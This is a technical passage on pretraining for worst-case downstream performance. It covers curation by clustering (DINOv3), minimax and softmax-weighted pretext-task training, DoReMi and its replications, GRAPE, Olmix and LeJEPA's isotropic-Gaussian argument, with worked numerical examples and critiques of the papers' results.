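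Vo and colleagues report that, for web images, satellite images and text, encoders trained on data curated this way outperformed those trained on the raw data and matched or beat those trained on manually curated data. *DINOv3* applied the method to about 17 billion public Instagram images and kept 1.7 billion. Its developers also retrieved images similar to those in chosen seed datasets and added some public datasets outright. They compared the options in shorter training runs. The last column, calculated from the others, gives each option's largest gap to the best option on any test.

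| Pretraining data | ImageNet, linear probe | ImageNet, nearest neighbour | ObjectNet | Species | Landmark retrieval (Paris) | Largest shortfall, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8 | 80.1 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 | 22.6 |
| Clustering | 85.4 | 79.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 | 5.7 |
| Retrieval | 86.7 | 84.0 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 | 3.2 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 84.6 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 | 0 |

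Clustering barely changed the ImageNet scores but added 11 points on species and 22 on landmarks, as expected if it mainly helps with rare content. It worked much better than resampling by group did on small biased datasets, probably because a pool of 17 billion images can still be varied after losing nine tenths of its contents.

The full mixture's lead is harder to interpret because ImageNet itself supplied a tenth of its training batches. The tests also leave out segmentation and depth estimation, where DINOv3 is strongest. DINOv3's loss still pushes representations to spread evenly, which suits balanced data. Part of the benefit of clustering may therefore come from this match between loss and data, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

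Clustering requires running an encoder over the entire pool, so it takes the most compute of these remedies. It also depends on the form of the data. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) notes that a version designed for microscope slide patches doesn't carry over directly to three-dimensional scans, where one report describes the whole volume.

### Who decides which concepts count as balanced

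Nobody lists the concepts by hand in this procedure, but people still make choices that determine them. The first is which encoder produces the vectors. DINOv3 used DINOv2. Vo and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet for their web images, according to *Balancing Web Data Distributions*, a summary of their work. If the encoder groups photographs by background, the procedure balances backgrounds. Two tissue types fall into the same clusters if the encoder has suppressed the difference between them, and the rarer type then stays rare.

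The second choice is the level of detail at which to balance the data. Chen (2025), in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, built a four-level hierarchy of tissue images and found that sampling evenly at one level left nearly the greatest possible imbalance at the other level studied. Similarly, a set of photographs could contain equal numbers of animals and vehicles, or equal numbers of each species and each car model. Neither option is neutral, and which is better depends on the downstream task.

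When images are selected by retrieval, the choice of seed datasets explicitly determines which content is favored. DINOv3 uses seed datasets chosen to cover concepts relevant to downstream tasks, which partly explains its gains on familiar benchmarks. Tasks that resemble none of the seed datasets don't get this benefit. The image pool is also a limit because it comes from Instagram, and no sampling rule can add content that people don't post there.

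Making clusters equal in size also doesn't make features independent. In a dataset of 900 landbirds and 100 waterbirds, with 95% of each on the matching background, V between bird and background is 0.78. Cutting the landbirds to 100 makes the classes equal, but 95% of each still match, and V rises to 0.90. Breaking the correlation would require equal numbers of each combination of features, as in the weaker LAION subset, and so would need some record of both features.

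A few thousand labelled images are enough to check a curated set before pretraining. Before and after curation, one can count how often each core feature appears and calculate V between each core feature and each suspected surface feature. If a core feature became more common but its correlation with the background also rose, the new dataset may be worse for the groups that curation was meant to help.

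## Training for the hardest of several pretraining tasks

Curating a dataset changes how often each kind of example appears, but the encoder still trains on the average loss. That average can be low even when the encoder does badly on one kind of prediction that a later task depends on. Minimax pretraining splits the pretext task into several tasks and minimises the largest of their losses instead of the average.

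Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed this idea for masked prediction in *Task-Robust Pre-Training for Worst-Case Downstream Adaptation*. They worry that features of simple patterns can dominate pretraining when a downstream task also needs semantic features. For instance, a masked-image model might lower its loss mostly by continuing textures and learn little about the boundaries between objects.

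### The goal and its substitute

The ideal encoder would need few labelled examples even on its most demanding downstream task. Wang and colleagues write this goal as

$$\min_\theta \max_\lambda N_\lambda(\theta, \epsilon, \delta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights. $N_\lambda$ is the number of examples that task $\lambda$ needs if fine-tuning from $\theta$ is to come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible loss with probability at least $1-\delta$. Minimising this directly would mean fine-tuning on every downstream task after every change to the encoder, so they minimise the largest pretraining loss instead:

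$$\min_\theta \max_t L_t(\theta),$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss on pretext task $t$.

Suppose that an encoder has a single weight $\theta$ and that three pretext tasks have losses $\theta^2$, $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-3)^2$.

| What training minimises | $\theta$ | First loss | Second loss | Third loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Largest loss | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

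Minimax cuts the third loss from 4 to 2.25, but it more than doubles the other two and raises the average. With a hundred copies of the first task, the average solution would move towards zero, but the minimax solution would stay the same. The choice of pretext tasks therefore affects the minimax solution, but the number of similar ones doesn't. If none of the tasks requires the core feature, minimax training won't make the model learn it.

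The difference can be far larger. With 100 tasks that have loss $\theta^2$ and one that has loss $100(\theta-1)^2$, minimising the average gives $\theta = 0.5$ and a worst loss of 25. Minimax gives $\theta = 10/11$ and a loss of 0.83 on every task. Wang and colleagues use this family of examples to show that the ratio can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. (Their formula for the minimax solution has a minus sign where it needs a plus, which slightly understates the ratio.)

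### Softmax-weighted gradient descent

Training on only the task with the largest loss would be unstable, because the identity of that task can change at every step. Wang and colleagues therefore use all the tasks and give the harder ones more weight:

1. Estimate each task's loss on the current batch.
2. Calculate the weights $w_t = e^{\alpha L_t} / \sum_s e^{\alpha L_s}$.
3. Take one gradient step on the weighted sum $\sum_t w_t L_t$, treating the weights as constants.

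The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly training concentrates on the hardest task. If three tasks have losses of 0.5, 1 and 2, their weights at $\alpha = 1$ are 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63. At $\alpha = 5$, over 99% of the weight falls on the last task.

With a fixed $\alpha$, the weighted gradient is the gradient of $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_t e^{\alpha L_t}$, so the procedure minimises a smooth approximation to the largest loss rather than the largest loss itself. In the three-task example, minimising this approximation at $\alpha = 1$ gives $\theta \approx 1.41$ and losses of 1.98, 1.98 and 2.54, which lie between those of the average and minimax solutions.

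The weights also depend on the units of the losses. If the losses 0.5, 1 and 2 were ten times smaller, the weights at $\alpha = 1$ would be 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36, and training would hardly differ from minimising the average. This is a problem when one task predicts words or categories and another predicts depths, since their losses have no common unit.

Wang and colleagues prove that the largest loss approaches its minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of steps. The proof assumes convex losses, which deep networks don't have, and it requires $\alpha$ to grow roughly with the square root of the step number, but they kept $\alpha$ at 1 in their experiments. With moderate values of the other constants (10 for both the largest loss and the product of starting distance and steepest slope), the theorem would require $\alpha$ to reach about 4,200 after a million steps on nine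 tasks. The experiments are therefore better described as a mild reweighting towards hard tasks than as strict minimax training.

### Masking by part of speech

The first experiment used a BERT model with 110 million parameters. Wang and colleagues divided masked-word prediction into nine tasks, one for each part of speech (verbs, nouns, adjectives, determiners, adverbs, pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and interjections). An automatic tagger labeled each word's part of speech. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding.

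| Task | Published BERT | Parts of speech, no minimax | Parts of speech, minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (entailment) | 84.6 | 84.9 | 85.6 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 71.2 | 72.6 | 76.9 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 90.5 | 89.1 | 88.6 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 52.2 | 54.4 | 61.4 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 85.8 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 88.9 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
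| RTE (entailment) | 66.4 | 68.2 | 70.7 |
| Largest shortfall from the best column, points | 9.2 | 7.0 | 2.2 |

The last two columns make the fairest comparison, because both models use the same division into parts of speech. Minimax raised seven of the eight scores and lowered QNLI by half a point. The largest gain, 7 points, was on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. The comparison with published BERT is less clean because that model came from a separate training run, but it shows a cost that the minimax comparison hides. QNLI and SST-2 were already 1.4 and 2.7 points below BERT before minimax entered the picture, so most of the deficit on those tasks comes from the new training setup. (The paper's discussion puts the final deficits at 1 and 1.9 points, while its own table gives 1.9 and 2.2.)

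The shortfalls in the last row are a better guide than the scores in the BERT column, and they favour the method. Wang and colleagues call CoLA the most challenging task because it has the lowest BERT score, but that score is a correlation, while most of the others are accuracies.

None of these scores has repeated runs or error bars. That matters most for CoLA and RTE, which have relatively few training examples and whose scores tend to vary more with the random seed. A half-point difference on SST-2 could easily be chance. The 7-point gain on CoLA is harder to dismiss, but someone deciding whether to adopt the method would want to see it repeated across several pretraining seeds.

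### Images, segmentation maps and depth maps

The second experiment extended the masked autoencoder. Each training example combined a photograph with a segmentation map and a depth map. The encoder received some patches of all three, and a separate decoder reconstructed the hidden parts of each. Other networks had produced the maps, so this was not purely self-supervised pretraining, because a segmentation network learns from human labels. (The paper names Mask2Former, a segmentation network, and GPT-3, a language model that cannot estimate depth. The second name is presumably a mistake.)

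After pretraining, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder for classification and, on a set of indoor scenes, for segmentation and depth estimation. They compared minimax against equal weights and against three other ways of balancing tasks. Uncertainty weighting learns each task's weight from an estimate of the task's noise, GradNorm balances the sizes of the tasks' gradients, and dynamic weight averaging (DWA) sets the weights by how fast each task's loss falls. In the table, the depth score is the percentage of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

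| Balancing method | Pretraining data and passes | Segmentation overlap | Depth | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | ImageNetS50, 800 | 61.5 | 74.1 | 91.8 |
| GradNorm | ImageNetS50, 800 | 56.5 | 65.8 | 93.0 |
| Uncertainty | ImageNetS50, 800 | 54.5 | 70.2 | 92.6 |
| DWA | ImageNetS50, 800 | 52.7 | 65.7 | 93.4 |
| Equal weights | ImageNetS50, 800 | 51.9 | 52.1 | 92.2 |
| Minimax | ImageNet, 1,600 | 53.2 | 86.8 | 83.0 |
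| Uncertainty | ImageNet, 1,600 | 52.0 | 86.4 | 83.3 |

On ImageNetS50, a 50-class subset of ImageNet, minimax beat the best competing method by 5 points on segmentation and 3.9 on depth. It came last on classification, 0.4 to 1.6 points behind the others. On the full ImageNet, its lead over uncertainty weighting shrank to 1.2 points on segmentation and 0.4 on depth. This may be because the model already learns what the hardest pretext task requires from a large and varied dataset, so reweighting adds less. The larger test left out the other competing methods and equal weights, so we can't tell how much any balancing helps at that scale.

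In segmentation, the encoder pretrained on 50 classes scored 61.5, while the one pretrained on a thousand classes for twice as many passes scored only 53.2, although both were tested on the same indoor test set according to the description. The depth score rose from 74.1 to 86.8. The two experiments may have used different fine-tuning settings, in which case only comparisons within one dataset mean much. These results also come from single runs.

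Wang and colleagues report that minimax takes twice as much compute as equal weights. Uncertainty weighting also takes twice as much, DWA three times and GradNorm four times. Equal weights with twice as much training would have been a useful extra baseline.

### What the theory guarantees

The theory assumes that every downstream loss is a mixture of the pretraining losses, $\ell_\lambda = \sum_t \lambda_t \ell_t$, with nonnegative weights $\lambda_t$ that sum to 1. It also assumes that the losses are strongly convex, which means they curve upwards like a bowl, and that the lowest possible loss on every task is zero.

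Proposition 5.1 states that the worst downstream loss at the start of fine-tuning is no higher after minimax pretraining than after average pretraining. This follows almost by definition, because a weighted average of losses can't exceed the largest of them, so the worst mixture of pretraining tasks is always a single task. The worst downstream loss is therefore the largest pretraining loss, which minimax pretraining minimises.

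The proposition gives no guarantee for a downstream task outside the mixture, and minimax can do worse than average pretraining on such a task. If we add a downstream task with loss $(\theta+1)^2$ to the three-task example, its loss is 4 after average pretraining and 6.25 after minimax. Real tasks can easily fall outside the mixture. For instance, no combination of word-guessing losses is a sentiment-classification loss. The image experiment comes closer to meeting the assumption, because segmentation and depth estimation appear both in pretraining and downstream. This may partly explain why its largest gains were on those two tasks.

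Theorem 5.4 connects the starting loss to the number of labelled examples. The argument has three steps:

1. For a strongly convex loss, a low starting loss means that the encoder starts close to the best weights for the task.
2. Gradient descent with small steps never leaves a ball around those best weights, and the ball's radius depends on the starting loss.
3. A smaller ball contains fewer distinguishable models, so fewer examples are enough to pick a good one.

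If $M$ is the worst starting loss over the downstream tasks, the resulting bound is

$$\max_\lambda N_\lambda \le \frac{8dB^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\left(1 + \frac{16L'}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{2M}{\mu}}\right) + \frac{8B^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $B$ the largest possible loss, $L'$ a limit on the loss's slope and $\mu$ a measure of its curvature.

Minimax lowers $M$ and therefore the upper bound on the number of examples, but this doesn't prove that the number itself is lower. The effect on the bound is also small, because $M$ appears inside a square root and a logarithm. If the factor multiplying $\sqrt{M}$ is 1,000, reducing $M$ from 4 to 2.25 shrinks the first term by about 4%. For a network the size of BERT, with $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the factor in front of the logarithm is 88 billion, which is far more than the number of labelled examples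 in any GLUE task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose for deep networks. The evidence for their method therefore has to come from the experiments.

### When the hardest task cannot improve

A task's loss may be large because the encoder is poorly suited to it or because the task is unpredictable. Minimax treats both cases the same way. Suppose the first of the three example tasks has noisy targets that add 5 to its loss whatever the encoder does, making the loss $\theta^2 + 5$. Minimising the average still gives $\theta = 1$, because adding a constant doesn't change the gradient. Minimax now gives $\theta = 2/3$, which raises the third task's loss from 2.25 to 5.44, compared with 4 under average training. If the noise adds 9 or more, minimax gives $\theta = 0$, and the third task has no effect on the solution.

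Word prediction has this problem even with clean text. A missing determiner is usually easy to guess from context, while many nouns may fit the same gap. A softmax over raw losses can therefore keep most of its weight on nouns even after the model has learned all it can about them from context. The small $\alpha$ in the BERT experiment limits this effect, but it also limits the emphasis on neglected tasks.

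The usual answer is to compare each loss with the best loss achievable on that task. The excess loss is

$$E_t(\theta) = L_t(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_t(\theta').$$

In the noisy example, subtracting the constant restores the original minimax solution of 1.5. As another example, suppose a model has a loss of 3.1 on nouns, where the best possible is 3.0, and 1.0 on determiners, where the best possible is 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, weighting by raw loss gives nouns 89% of the weight, while weighting by excess loss (0.1 for nouns and 0.5 for determiners) gives nouns 40%.

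The same correction appears in neighbouring fields. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) uses it for tasks with mislabelled examples, whose loss stays high without giving any useful training signal. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) shows that the correction can be needed even without such noise. If two groups of patients come from the same population but one has had extra medical tests, that group's best achievable loss can be lower because its records contain more information. Comparing raw losses would then make the other group look neglected when it isn't.

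Nobody knows the best achievable loss of a large model, so researchers estimate it with a reference model. If the reference model is poor at a task, the estimated excess loss on that task will be small, and training will give the task little weight even if much room for improvement remains.

### From topics in a corpus to data mixtures

The early evidence for measuring loss against a baseline came from language modelling. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on restaurant reviews and news. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 32 equally likely words. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews. Training on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% news raised this to 43, even though the number of reviews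 was the same.

Topic CVaR (conditional value at risk) automatically sorts sentences into ten topics and trains on the worst mixture of them. To keep the worst case realistic, it limits how far a topic's share of that mixture can exceed its share of the training data. With a limit of five times, a topic that makes up 10% of the data can make up at most half of the worst mixture. The baseline is a simple model of word pairs, fitted separately to each topic.

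When reviews made up 10% of the training data, this lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, and by 4 points on hotel reviews, which weren't in the training data. Removing the baseline made the method focus almost entirely on news, which is inherently harder to predict, and much of the benefit on reviews disappeared. Removing the topics and looking for the worst individual sentences instead raised perplexity above 80, because the hardest sentences were often garbled ones that no real test would contain. Dividing the data into tasks therefore protects minimax from outliers as well as expressing what one cares about.

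Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used the same principle to choose training data for a larger model. Their domains are sources of text, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. The procedure is:

1. Train a small reference model on some initial mixture of domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with a minimax loss. At each step, multiply each domain's weight by an amount that grows exponentially with the proxy's excess loss over the reference, counting any negative excess on a single token as zero.
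3. Average each domain's weight over the whole run.
4. Train the large model in the ordinary way, on data sampled in those proportions.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on The Pile, a collection of 22 domains. They used two models with 280 million parameters to choose the domain proportions for a model with 8 billion parameters, which took 8% of the compute needed to train the large model. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-completion tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with The Pile's default proportions, and it reached the default model's accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. In tests with the small models, using only the proxy's raw loss or only the reference's loss gave smaller gains.

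The method raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut that of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model still improved on every domain, including arXiv. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, while training on the domains in between also helps with other domains. The exact proportions shouldn't be taken too literally, because a proxy with a billion parameters put most of the extra weight on a different web collection.

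These experiments also test minimax pretraining directly, since the proxy is a minimax-trained model. The table gives log perplexity, where lower is better.

| Model | Worst domain | Average | Domains better than default, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million, default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | – |
| 280 million, minimax loss (proxy) | 2.33 | 2.27 | 19 |
| 280 million, new mixture | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 |
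| 1 billion, default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 | – |
| 1 billion, minimax loss (proxy) | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 |
| 1 billion, new mixture | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 |

The minimax loss helped the smaller model slightly and made the larger one worse on every domain, including the worst one. Sampling the data in the proportions the proxy found did better at both sizes. These results suggest that the approach of Wang and colleagues, whose language model had 110 million parameters, may not scale up well.

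Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying losses by weights works less well than changing how often the model receives each domain, but that can't be true in general. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) analyses a simple model with squared error and proves that, when each domain has its own well-chosen loss weight, no change of mixture with a shared learning rate can do better on all domains at once. Those weights are tuned for the final losses, however, whereas the proxy's weights shift toward whichever domain currently lags. The billion-parameter failure may therefore come from the rule that sets the weights.

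### Replications of DoReMi

Later tests have had mixed results. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of text sources and compared several mixing methods with equal sampling of every source. DoReMi lowered average perplexity by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three combinations and raised it by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points in the other three. The largest increase was on a combination of web text, code and Wikipedia, where equal sampling had a perplexity of 41.6.

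The comparison isn't entirely fair to DoReMi, because it uses the average over domains, while DoReMi is designed to minimize the worst excess loss. The models were also small, and most of the training runs were short. But Xie argues for the method largely by citing average improvements, and an increase of 6.9 points is too large to attribute to the use of an average.

Chen and colleagues trace the failures to the weight update's assumption that training on one domain affects only that domain's loss. Training on web text can greatly reduce a model's loss on Wikipedia, while training on code may reduce it less. A rule that ignores such transfer can give weight to a lagging domain when training on a different domain would help it more. Their own method, also called Aioli, measures these cross-effects during training. It beat equal sampling in all six combinations, but by only 0.27 points on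 average. Any minimax method should therefore have to beat equal sampling, which requires no extra training runs.

The choice of reference model matters even more. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compared two versions of DoReMi, one with a reference model trained on domains in proportion to their size and the other with one trained on equal shares from each domain. The table gives their losses at the largest training budget, along with those for the OLMo models' sampling scheme.

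| Mixture | ARC (science questions) | Flores (translation) | MATH | MBPP (code) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi, proportional reference | 1.48 | 2.54 | 1.47 | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| DoReMi, equal-share reference | 1.96 | 6.02 | 2.42 | 3.74 | 1.77 |
| OLMo sampling | 1.40 | 2.55 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.45 |

Changing only the reference mixture more than doubled the loss on translation and tripled it on code. Even the better version did worse than OLMo's sampling on four of the five tasks and was practically level on the fifth. Xie and colleagues had found that the reference also mattered, though less, on a dataset with eight domains. Their first round used an equal-share reference and did no better than equal shares. Their second round used a reference trained on the first round's proportions and did as well as proportions that other researchers had tuned on the downstream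 tasks. A second round is therefore sensible, and a large change between rounds is a sign that the first reference was poor.

Noisy loss estimates add to the difficulty. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), the weights may settle only after training has covered a large part of the corpus, which removes much of the saving. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that outliers tend to dominate worst-case objectives and cites an earlier remedy that discards a fraction of the examples with the highest loss. However, the discarded examples may belong to the rare group that the worst-case objective was meant to protect.

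Choosing domains by raw loss can work. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) favours the domains with the highest loss at each step, without any reference, and reports more efficient training than with fixed mixtures. Its sampling moved towards philosophy papers, technology discussions and books, and away from code and scientific articles. The method may have worked because the favoured domains are hard but not noisy. A domain full of badly scanned text would be a harder test.

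### Measuring progress instead of loss

A reference model is unnecessary if one tracks how quickly each task improves. Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, define a task's rate of improvement as

$$r_n = \frac{L_n(\theta_k) - L_n(\theta_{k+1})}{L_n(\theta_k)},$$

the share of its loss that one training step removes. Their algorithm keeps two sets of weights. It raises the weight of the downstream tasks that are improving most slowly, then samples more from the training domains whose gradients help those tasks. Because the second step looks at how domains affect tasks, it allows for the transfer that DoReMi's update ignores. Updating the weights every 100 steps adds about 15% to the gradient computations.

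They tested it on six reasoning tasks, with training text sorted into 20 topics. The baselines were equal sampling and DoGE, an earlier method that also uses gradients but weights all the tasks equally. With 700 million parameters, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Method | ARC-C | ARC-E | LogiQA | PIQA | SciQ | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 28.1 | 53.0 | 28.6 | 62.7 | 84.0 | 32.3 | 48.1 |
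| DoGE | 29.6 | 57.6 | 26.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 31.1 | 48.7 |
| GRAPE | 28.9 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 65.6 | 84.5 | 34.2 | 49.6 |

DoGE gained more on three tasks but fell below equal sampling on the other three, by up to 2.6 points. GRAPE improved five tasks and left LogiQA unchanged, which is the pattern a minimax method should produce, at a modest scale. With 125 million parameters, GRAPE's average gain was larger (44.2% against 40.9%), and LogiQA fell by 0.3 points.

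Weighting tasks by their rate of improvement doesn't solve the noise problem, however. A task that has reached its lowest possible loss has a rate of zero, just like a task that has had little training, so its weight will keep growing. Fan and colleagues found that late in training, the larger model's weight was concentrated on a single difficult task, while the smaller model's was spread over several. They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to conflicts between tasks, but a task with nothing left to learn could produce the same concentration. Checking whether the favoured task's loss is still falling would distinguish these explanations, and capping each task's weight would limit the harm.

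GRAPE also needs validation examples from every downstream task, so the tasks must be known in advance. DoReMi and the part-of-speech method do not need these examples, but they assume that their domains or word classes represent the downstream tasks.

### Fitting a model of the mixture

Some recent practice has moved away from minimax updates. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind the data mixture of the Olmo 3 models. They train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts each downstream task's loss from the proportions, and choose the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss over 52 tasks. They need about three small models per domain. In a test with a billion-parameter model and 64 domains, the resulting mixture improved downstream performance by about 12% over sampling each domain in proportion to its size.

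This approach needs no reference model and avoids the instability of changing weights during training. But it optimises an average, so the chosen mixture can still do badly on a weak task. Because Chen and colleagues fit a separate formula for each task, one could use the same small models to choose a mixture that minimises the largest predicted shortfall, measured for each task against the best mixture for that task. Shortfalls would compare tasks of different difficulty more fairly than raw losses. This would add a second optimisation over the fitted formulas, which takes very little compute compared with pretraining.

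Chen and colleagues found that small models with at least 15 million parameters ranked data mixtures much as a billion-parameter model did (a rank correlation above 0.89), while models with one million were unreliable (0.73). Those correlations are for average performance, and predictions for a single worst task will probably be noisier. A worst-case objective may also call for more text from a rare domain than exists. Repeating the same documents too often harms training, so Chen and colleagues limit how often the mixture can repeat any domain. With such a limit, the hardest task may stay hard until someone collects more data for it.

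## Pretraining when the downstream tasks are unknown

Minimax training needs a list of tasks or domains to protect. Someone who pretrains a general-purpose encoder may have no such list but still want a guarantee for whatever task comes up. No guarantee can cover every task, so each theory below restricts the set of tasks, and its guarantee depends heavily on that restriction.

### Why some task must always fail

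If an encoder gives two different images the same vector, any classifier on top of it must give both images the same answer, so it misclassifies one of them on any task that labels them differently. Similarly, if the encoder suppresses a feature that has two equally common values and is independent of everything the encoder keeps, no classifier on top of it can predict that feature with more than 50% accuracy. The encoder's scaled shortfall on that task is 100%, however good its other features are. Over the set of all tasks, every encoder that suppresses such a feature gets the same worst-task score, so that score doesn't help to choose between them.

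Keeping all inputs distinct isn't enough either if the downstream user trains a linear probe. Four points in a plane have 16 two-class labellings, and a straight line can produce at most 14 of them.

Positive results therefore assume something about the task. Tinati and Tu (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, analyse pretraining followed by linear regression on $n$ labelled examples. When both datasets are large, the excess error has one part that depends on the labelled data and another that shrinks in proportion to $n/m$, where $m$ is the number of pretraining examples. But they assume that the ideal pretrained representation can express the downstream target exactly. If pretraining suppresses a feature the target needs, this assumption fails, and more unlabelled data may not help.

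### LeJEPA's answer for linear probes

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue that when the downstream task is unknown, an encoder's vectors should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same variance in every direction.

For linear probes, they compare two embeddings that contain the same features and have the same total variance. One spreads the variance equally over all directions and the other doesn't. The probe is ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights. If a label depends on only one direction of the embedding, the probe's predictions are too small by the fraction

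$$\frac{\text{penalty}}{\text{variance} + \text{penalty}}.$$

Take two directions with a total variance of 2, and measure the penalty per labelled example:

| Variance of the direction | Shrinkage, penalty 0.1 | Shrinkage, penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (unequal embedding) | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 (unequal embedding) | 50% | 9% |
| 1 (both directions of the equal embedding) | 9% | 1% |

With a penalty of 0.1, equalising the variances reduces the largest shrinkage from 50% to 9% and raises the smallest from 5% to 9%. That is a good trade for someone who doesn't know which direction the task will depend on. With ten times as many labels and the same total penalty (last column), all the shrinkages are smaller, so equal variance matters most when labels are scarce.

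Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, without a penalty, the probe's weights vary more from one labelled sample to the next when the variances are unequal. In this example, the weights' total variance is about five times as large ($1/1.9 + 1/0.1 = 10.5$, against 2). The predictions from both embeddings are still identical, because an unpenalised probe can undo any rescaling of the directions. The linear argument for equal variance therefore applies only to penalised probes. So does the earlier argument for whitening, which equalises the variances of a finished encoder without new pretraining.

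### The theorem for nearest-neighbour and kernel probes

Equal variance alone doesn't require a Gaussian. That part of the result comes from probes that average the labels of nearby examples. If the embedding is denser on one side of a query, more of the neighbours lie on that side, and the average is biased towards their labels. For a probe that uses all neighbours within a fixed distance, the part of the squared bias that depends on the shape of the embedding is proportional to

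$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla \log p(z)\|^2\right],$$

where $p$ is the density of the embedding vectors $z$. This quantity, the Fisher information, is large when the density changes steeply. For a given set of variances, a Gaussian has the lowest value, which is the sum of one over each variance. For a given total variance, that sum is lowest when all the variances are equal. In the two-direction example, it is 10.5 for the unequal Gaussian and 2 for the equal one.

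Balestriero and LeCun's nearest-neighbour theorem concerns an average over tasks, although they describe the result as minimising worst-case risk. The theorem assumes that labels change equally strongly, on average, along every direction of the embedding. For kernel probes, which give closer examples more weight, they consider the worst smooth target but minimise only an upper bound on the probe's bias for that target.

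An isotropic embedding is the best choice only when we have no reason to expect some directions to matter more than others. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026), which extends the method to several kinds of input, points out that a different assumption about the tasks leads to a different ideal distribution. Suppose that the average squared slope of the labels is 9 along one direction and 1 along the other. With a total variance of 2, the best Gaussian has variances of 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing each squared slope by its variance and adding the results gives $9/1.5 + 1/0.5 = 8$, compared with 10 for equal variances.

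### The regulariser

LeJEPA pulls the vectors of an image's views together and adds a regulariser called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation) to prevent collapse. At each training step, SIGReg does the following:

1. Draw random directions in the embedding space. Balestriero and LeCun recommend 1,024.
2. Project the batch of vectors onto each direction, which gives one list of numbers per direction.
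3. Compare each list with a standard Gaussian. The comparison uses the Epps–Pulley test, which measures the gap between the average of $e^{itx}$ over the numbers $x$ and its Gaussian value $e^{-t^2/2}$ at several values of $t$.
4. Average the gaps over all the directions and add the result to the loss.

A distribution whose projections are standard Gaussians in every direction must be an isotropic Gaussian. Each training step checks a newly drawn subset of directions. The total loss is $(1-\lambda)$ times the distance between views plus $\lambda$ times SIGReg, with a recommended $\lambda$ of 0.05. The method needs no negatives or teacher network, and its compute grows only linearly with the batch size.

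If the test in step 3 checked only the mean and variance, LeJEPA would become VICReg in the limit of many directions. LeJEPA may therefore share the hidden bias toward equal-sized clusters that Assran and colleagues found in VICReg, so shuffling the training data thoroughly is a sensible precaution here too.

### Weak features and missing features

The linear comparison assumes that both embeddings capture the same features. It shows that equalising the variances protects a feature that the encoder represents weakly. Equalising them does not protect a suppressed feature, because the embedding has no direction representing that feature.

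As with contrastive losses, an encoder can minimise LeJEPA's loss without encoding the core feature. Suppose that images of birds vary in background colour, lighting and the bird's shape, which are independent and each have a Gaussian distribution. If augmentation changes none of them, an encoder with two outputs can output background colour and lighting. Both views of an image then get the same vector, and the vectors follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, so both parts of the loss are at their minimum. A probe trained on these vectors to predict the bird's shape does no better than guessing. An encoder that outputs shape and lighting has the same loss.

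### LeJEPA's results, task by task

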